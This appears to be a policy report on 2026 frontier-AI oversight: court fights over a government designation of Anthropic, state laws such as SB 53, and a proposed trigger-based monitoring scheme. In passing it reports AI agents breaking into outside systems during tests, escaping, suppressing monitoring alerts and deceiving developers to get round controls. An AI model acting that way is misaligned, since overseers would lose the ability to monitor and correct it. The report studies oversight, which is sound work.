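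Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures at issue in the case before her. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public and had not followed the procedure Congress laid down. The government appealed. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supplies during a conflict.

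Both rulings were preliminary, and the Washington judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful. The two courts weighed the harm from a mistake very differently. Lin was concerned about what happens to a company, and to public debate, if officials can call the company a security threat for disagreeing with them. The appeals court treated the main harm from the designation as one company's financial loss.

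Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests later disclosed in July. Those incidents do not vindicate the designation, because Hegseth's reasons concerned the company's contract terms, not its control of its agents. An early warning is correct only if it identifies something connected to the harm. If any later trouble counted, almost every accusation against a fast-growing developer would eventually seem correct.

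The designation shows that a government can act against a developer within days when it wants to. It also shows the danger of that power without clear conditions for its use. A developer that sees a rival punished for stating a safety limit may keep its own limits vague. Overseers would then know less about how companies expect their models to behave.

### The federal Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration took a more cooperative approach to the whole industry. On 29 September the president and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

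The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If it is the Force's main tool, Clayton will have to rely on persuasion, federal contracts, or agencies with legal powers, such as the FTC. His other job, as director of national intelligence, could still make him useful, because it lets him see classified reports of cyberattacks that a state attorney general cannot see. He might connect an intrusion in Australia with one in California before either became public.

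But developers would have to trust Clayton with bad news. They know that in February the same administration used a national-security label against a company in a contract dispute, and that it welcomed xAI onto military networks while other governments were investigating Grok. Clayton could reduce their doubts by stating publicly, before the next incident, what conduct would lead to an inquiry and how a company could end one.

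## Laws and proposals: what AI regulators can now see, and what would make them act

Most officials who responded to the incidents of 2025 and 2026 relied on general laws about consumer protection, nuisance and online content. Four newer laws apply specifically to frontier developers. They give officials much more information than before, but only the European Union's law lets them take a dangerous model off the market.

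California passed the first of the three American laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls SB 53 "very light-touch". An earlier version would have required outside audits starting in 2030, a delay the committee thought would give an auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments bring it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

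SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, places some duties on every "frontier developer", defined as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. New York and Illinois use much the same definitions. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

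| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | Over 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission |
| Revenue for full duties | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over $500 million | Over $500 million in the previous year | No minimum |
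| Regular reports | Public safety framework and model reports; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Public framework and model reports; statement of ownership | Public framework and model reports | Framework and model reports to the AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
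| Insider protection | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | None in this law | Anonymous internal channel; state hotline | General whistleblower law; confidential channel to the Commission |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No annual audit; outside evaluation of models under the code, with exceptions |
| Power to stop a model | None; fines | None on safety grounds; fines | None; fines | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

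The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU law. Meta declined to sign when the Commission published the code in July 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California makes developers publish their model reports, while the EU has them report directly to regulators. European officials may therefore see more, but outsiders can check a Californian report and complain if something is missing.

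### What the laws reveal about each kind of sign

The laws deal most directly with incidents, but the American definitions catch few early ones. SB 53 counts four things as a critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this causes death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
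- a catastrophe occurs, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it could have qualified only under the last heading, which excludes deception that a test was designed to bring out. In October OpenAI reported that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, which seems closer to what legislators had in mind. But OpenAI itself would be the first to judge whether the risk had materially increased.

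SB 53's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it doesn't apply to incidents the developer hasn't noticed. AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

Escalating conduct starts with small incidents, which developers in American states don't have to report. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but without naming the companies, so readers won't be able to tell whether several incidents happened at the same one.

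Officials can learn more about dangerous capabilities. SB 53 covers models a developer uses only internally, which matters because the July attack involved experimental models. Large developers must send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Some ways of evading oversight are now illegal in themselves. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it does so reasonably and in good faith. It may redact its published reports to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full version for five years. The penalties are small. According to Carahsoft, they are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in nearly $10 million a week,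 so a lie that brought a release forward by a week could earn it more than the fine.

Insiders have gained the most from the new laws. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to investigate. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company, update them every month, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. SB 53 already requires the monthly updates and quarterly summaries that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)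 presents as Illinois's advance on California. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, which is a serious gap given how often employees expose corporate fraud.

None of the four laws requires a company to tell anyone that its chief executive has misled the board. If SB 53 had existed in 2023, it might have covered Murati's allegation that Altman wrongly told her a model could skip OpenAI's internal safety review. The law punishes a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so this would depend on whether OpenAI's framework had promised that review. The law would not have covered her complaints about chaos and shifting goals. The whistleblower protections also cover only employees, so an outside director who warned the attorney general would not have them.

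Developers abroad or in hiding are even harder for regulators to monitor. California would struggle to get documents from a company with no staff or property in the United States, even if the company had released its model for anyone to download. All four laws rely on developers to identify themselves, and a group like Aum Shinrikyo would be unlikely to publish a safety framework. None of the laws requires sellers of chips or cloud computing to report a customer that is buying enough to train a frontier model.

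### A developer that outgrows the threshold

No law requires developers to report how fast they are growing. The EU requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. Large developers must disclose who owns them before developing or operating a model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Both rules help officials find a company, but not judge whether its safety staff are keeping up with its models.

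The revenue test also lags behind growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has already trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. On 1 January 2027, its annualized revenue is $100 million and doubling every four months.

| Date | Revenue, as a yearly rate | Revenue in the calendar year just ended | Large frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | $100 million | Under $500 million | No |
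| 1 January 2028 | $800 million | $337 million | No |
| 1 January 2029 | $6.4 billion | $2.7 billion | Yes |

The yearly rate passes $500 million in October 2027, but the full duties begin nearly 15 months later, when the company is almost 13 times larger. Until then it does not have to publish a safety framework or report on the risks of its internal models. It must report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets fines only for large developers, so the state would have to use another law to punish it for not reporting one. The Illinois law, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it, would not require audits until 90 days after the full duties begin, in April 2029.

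If the law multiplied the latest quarter's revenue by four, it would cover this developer a year earlier, when its revenue was running at $800 million a year. But it still wouldn't cover a developer that spends billions of dollars of investors' money and sells nothing.

### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety rules but penalises it for breaking them. In September 2026 the Midas Project, one of the advocacy groups OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules at least three times. OpenAI had published the required document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May. The contents page lists risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in each category,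 according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices matched the legal requirements. The company tested the models under the older framework and put Astra in the highest category for cyber risk, so the complaint about cyber risk may concern labels more than substance. The complaint is stronger on loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess that risk.

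The same group had already complained in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that its policy required extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. The company admitted that the policy's wording was "ambiguous". This is a weakness of the law as well as of the policy, because a developer can make its promises harder to break by wording them vaguely.

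No official is known to have acted on the September complaint. The title page of the California Attorney General's November lawsuit cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The suit makes a similar accusation, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but there is no evidence that the Midas Project prompted it. The unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, so the state could still use SB 53 in the lawsuit.

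Anyone can easily check the September complaint by comparing OpenAI's promise with three published reports. If officials ignored even this complaint, they would probably do little about those that require an investigation. But they may be looking into it confidentially, may have decided that OpenAI is right, or may have preferred a lawsuit that could change the company's practices. Even if a court treated each of the 12 missing ratings as a separate violation, the fine could not exceed $12 million.

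One complaint cannot show how often complaints lead to action. California could make that rate measurable by publishing how many complaints it receives and what it does about them. The annual reports due from 2027 will cover safety incidents and employees' reports, but not outsiders' complaints that a developer has broken its framework.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Officials and companies have called for stronger rules. Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Members of Congress have proposed independent security audits. OpenAI argued in August 2026 that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

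Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed in 2025 that the law should apply to companies that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing, instead of to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This would cover the developer that sells nothing, and it would cover the fast-growing developer sooner. If the fast-growing developer spent twice what it earned, it would spend about $670 million in 2027, and a $500 million spending threshold would apply to it from January 2028 instead of January 2029.

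Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include compute used to generate artificial training data or repeat a failed training run. They also ask what to do if one model designs a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold. SB 53 settles part of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not mention artificial data. If each state answers these questions differently, one model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Accountants have more experience measuring a company's spending than its compute, though a company might move some of that spending to a contractor.

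A law can cover the right companies and still leave open what officials should do about them. SB 53 is already partly company-based, since its revenue test applies to the developer and many of its duties concern the developer's procedures, but it sets no condition under which anyone must restrain a company.

### A clearinghouse for warnings

In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists proposed an early-warning system with three roles. Finders, such as a company's own testers, independent researchers or government institutes, report a dangerous capability or a security failure. A coordinator in government judges how serious the problem is and sends the report to defenders, specialists who can reduce the danger. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, describes these roles and extends them to models that developers use internally.

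Mehta proposes separate groups of defenders for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft and sabotage. Each would have a plan agreed in advance, such as isolating a network or withdrawing access to a model. The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as a method of getting around safeguards that works at two developers. This could prevent two agencies from each holding one warning sign and doing nothing.

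A clearinghouse would deal with warnings that reach nobody or reach the wrong office. It would not have helped the SEC's examiners, who received detailed complaints about Madoff and did not believe them, and it does not help when whoever finds a problem stays silent. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess them. Neither has the power to demand reports or enforce a response, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot.

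### Safety requirements modelled on bank capital

Mehta's second layer borrows from Basel III, the international rules that require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. A riskier AI model would need more testing, more independent audits and tighter controls. To measure how much damage a model could do, Mehta multiplies three numbers:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R.

C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system so far. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, measured against the most widely used model.

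In Mehta's example, a company uses a model internally as a research agent. C is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A is 0.70 and R is 0.15, which gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has revealed little about the tools the agent can use, so A could be as high as 0.85, and R could be as high as 0.25. The rule uses the upper figures:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵.

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵ in the example, so the company's secrecy puts the model in that tier.

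The system then checks how thoroughly people have tested the model. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on it, but hours count for less if the testers work for the developer or have limited access. The company's own 1,200 hours count as 360. Outside contractors add 196 and a government institute adds 32, for a total of 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The model also scores 0.62 out of 1 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The company would then have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to software that other systems use, give it to no new users, and pay for an independent evaluation. Mehta stresses that all the thresholds are illustrative.

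The formula works poorly for an event like the July attack, because a model in an isolated test environment has a reach (R) close to zero and so scores close to zero, however capable it is. Mehta proposes a small minimum value of R for this reason. But a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and full autonomy would need an R of at least 0.17 to enter the strictest tier, which is more than the example gives an agent with about 400 users. The rule would raise R once someone knew that the agents had escaped, but OpenAI learned of the escape from the victim of the attack.

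Measuring autonomy against the current leader also lets a model leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer. If a rival releases an agent twice as autonomous, the upper value of A for the model in the example falls from 0.85 to about 0.43, and its score falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵, which is below that tier. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the industry. But it also builds in the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, and a fixed scale would avoid this.

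### The surge index and its triggers

Mehta would also tighten the requirements for all the largest developers when the whole industry speeds up. The surge index tracks how fast their combined compute-at-risk is rising, how steeply scores on standard tests of AI agents are improving, and whether models have crossed preset danger levels. Bank regulators use the gap between credit and national income in a similar way, to decide when banks should hold more capital. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to a high reading but could decide against tightening.

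That obligation addresses a weakness in the bank records, where examiners gave good ratings to most fast-growing banks and never had to explain why. But if every developer's agents became twice as autonomous at the same time, every A and the combined score would stay the same, and the index would depend on the test results to reveal the surge. Mehta would also relax the requirements when progress slows, partly because politicians are more likely to keep rules that sometimes loosen. But slower progress does not make existing models less dangerous, so only requirements that deal with the speed of progress should loosen.

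Averages calculated over periods from weeks to a few quarters set the ordinary requirements, so a company gains little by delaying a release past a particular date. If a model crosses a danger level set in advance, a second kind of trigger lets the system tighten its controls at once, without waiting for the averages to change.

Mehta names seven ways the system could fail. Companies could capture the coordinator, or the government could abuse it. Compliance costs could protect large companies from smaller rivals, and developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Strict rules could slow useful research or push it underground. Companies could also race to pass a milestone before stricter rules apply, or hide their progress. Finally, companies could improve their scores without reducing the danger, which Mehta considers structurally the most important of the seven.

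The system could also give false reassurance, because its scores look precise but are estimates based on other estimates. AI capability has no balance sheet that an auditor could check, and no central bank could contain a dangerous model after it had spread. Mehta also assumes that the major developers obey the rules, so other policies would have to deal with developers who operate in secret.

### The case against fixed triggers

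Any threshold would give developers a reason to stay just below it, and weak banks seem to have done something similar by overstating their capital. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the same with computing thresholds, because companies can define training compute in different ways. Mehta proposes that outsiders apply a standard scoring table, publish both their score and the company's, and penalise serious misreporting. Similarly, the latest Basel rules prevent a bank's own models from reducing its calculated risk below 72.5% of the standard method's result. These measures would make gaming the thresholds riskier only if the outsiders have access to the company's systems.

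A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. The 1991 bank rule usually took effect late because banks' capital fell late, and a training-compute threshold missed o1-mini, a small but capable model. Officials can update a threshold, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year from 2027. But nobody yet knows which measurements predict harm. In a commentary on an OpenAI policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint's main requirements depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist, and estimates that developing them will take years. Meanwhile, officials could use triggers that are easier to verify, such as a late incident report or a refusal to let inspectors in. These reveal less about danger, so they would justify an inspection but not a ban.

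Small developers object that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold for training compute will eventually apply to companies far from the frontier. California's vetoed bill added a minimum training cost of $100 million to address this, and SB 53 bases most duties on revenue. Mehta would scale the requirements to a company's size and capabilities. Each of these protections makes it easier for a small company to grow unobserved. A short yearly statement of its computing use and the number of agents and safety staff it has would take a small company little work and would let officials see its growth before the full duties apply.

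The objection about political misuse is stronger after the Defense Department's action against Anthropic in 2026. A government could use a safety-reporting system to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes, and Mehta warns that a hostile administration could later inherit an honest voluntary scheme. The proposed protections are a legal limit on how officials may use the reports, court review, an independent oversight board, and an expiry date after which legislators must renew the system. A trigger fixed in advance also gives some protection, because officials have to show that a stated condition has occurred, which the department did not have to do when it acted against Anthropic. But politicians could still choose a condition that only one company meets.

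Nobody has yet tested a trigger scheme for AI in operation. The thresholds in the four laws determine who must report, not when an official must restrain a company. Developers apply their own triggers, as OpenAI did when it put Astra in its highest category for cyber risk, but OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided what should follow. Developers can also change these rules. Mehta notes that Anthropic's early safety policy included commitments to pause, which the company replaced in February 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

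Mehta's paper proposes exercises in which one team simulates a theft or a sudden jump in capability, and another tries to respond. The organisers would measure how long it takes to assess the warning and limit the damage, and compare the results with current practice. The paper contains no experiments. Such exercises could show whether a report reaches the right people in time, but they would reveal much less about whether those people would restrict a real product that millions of customers use.
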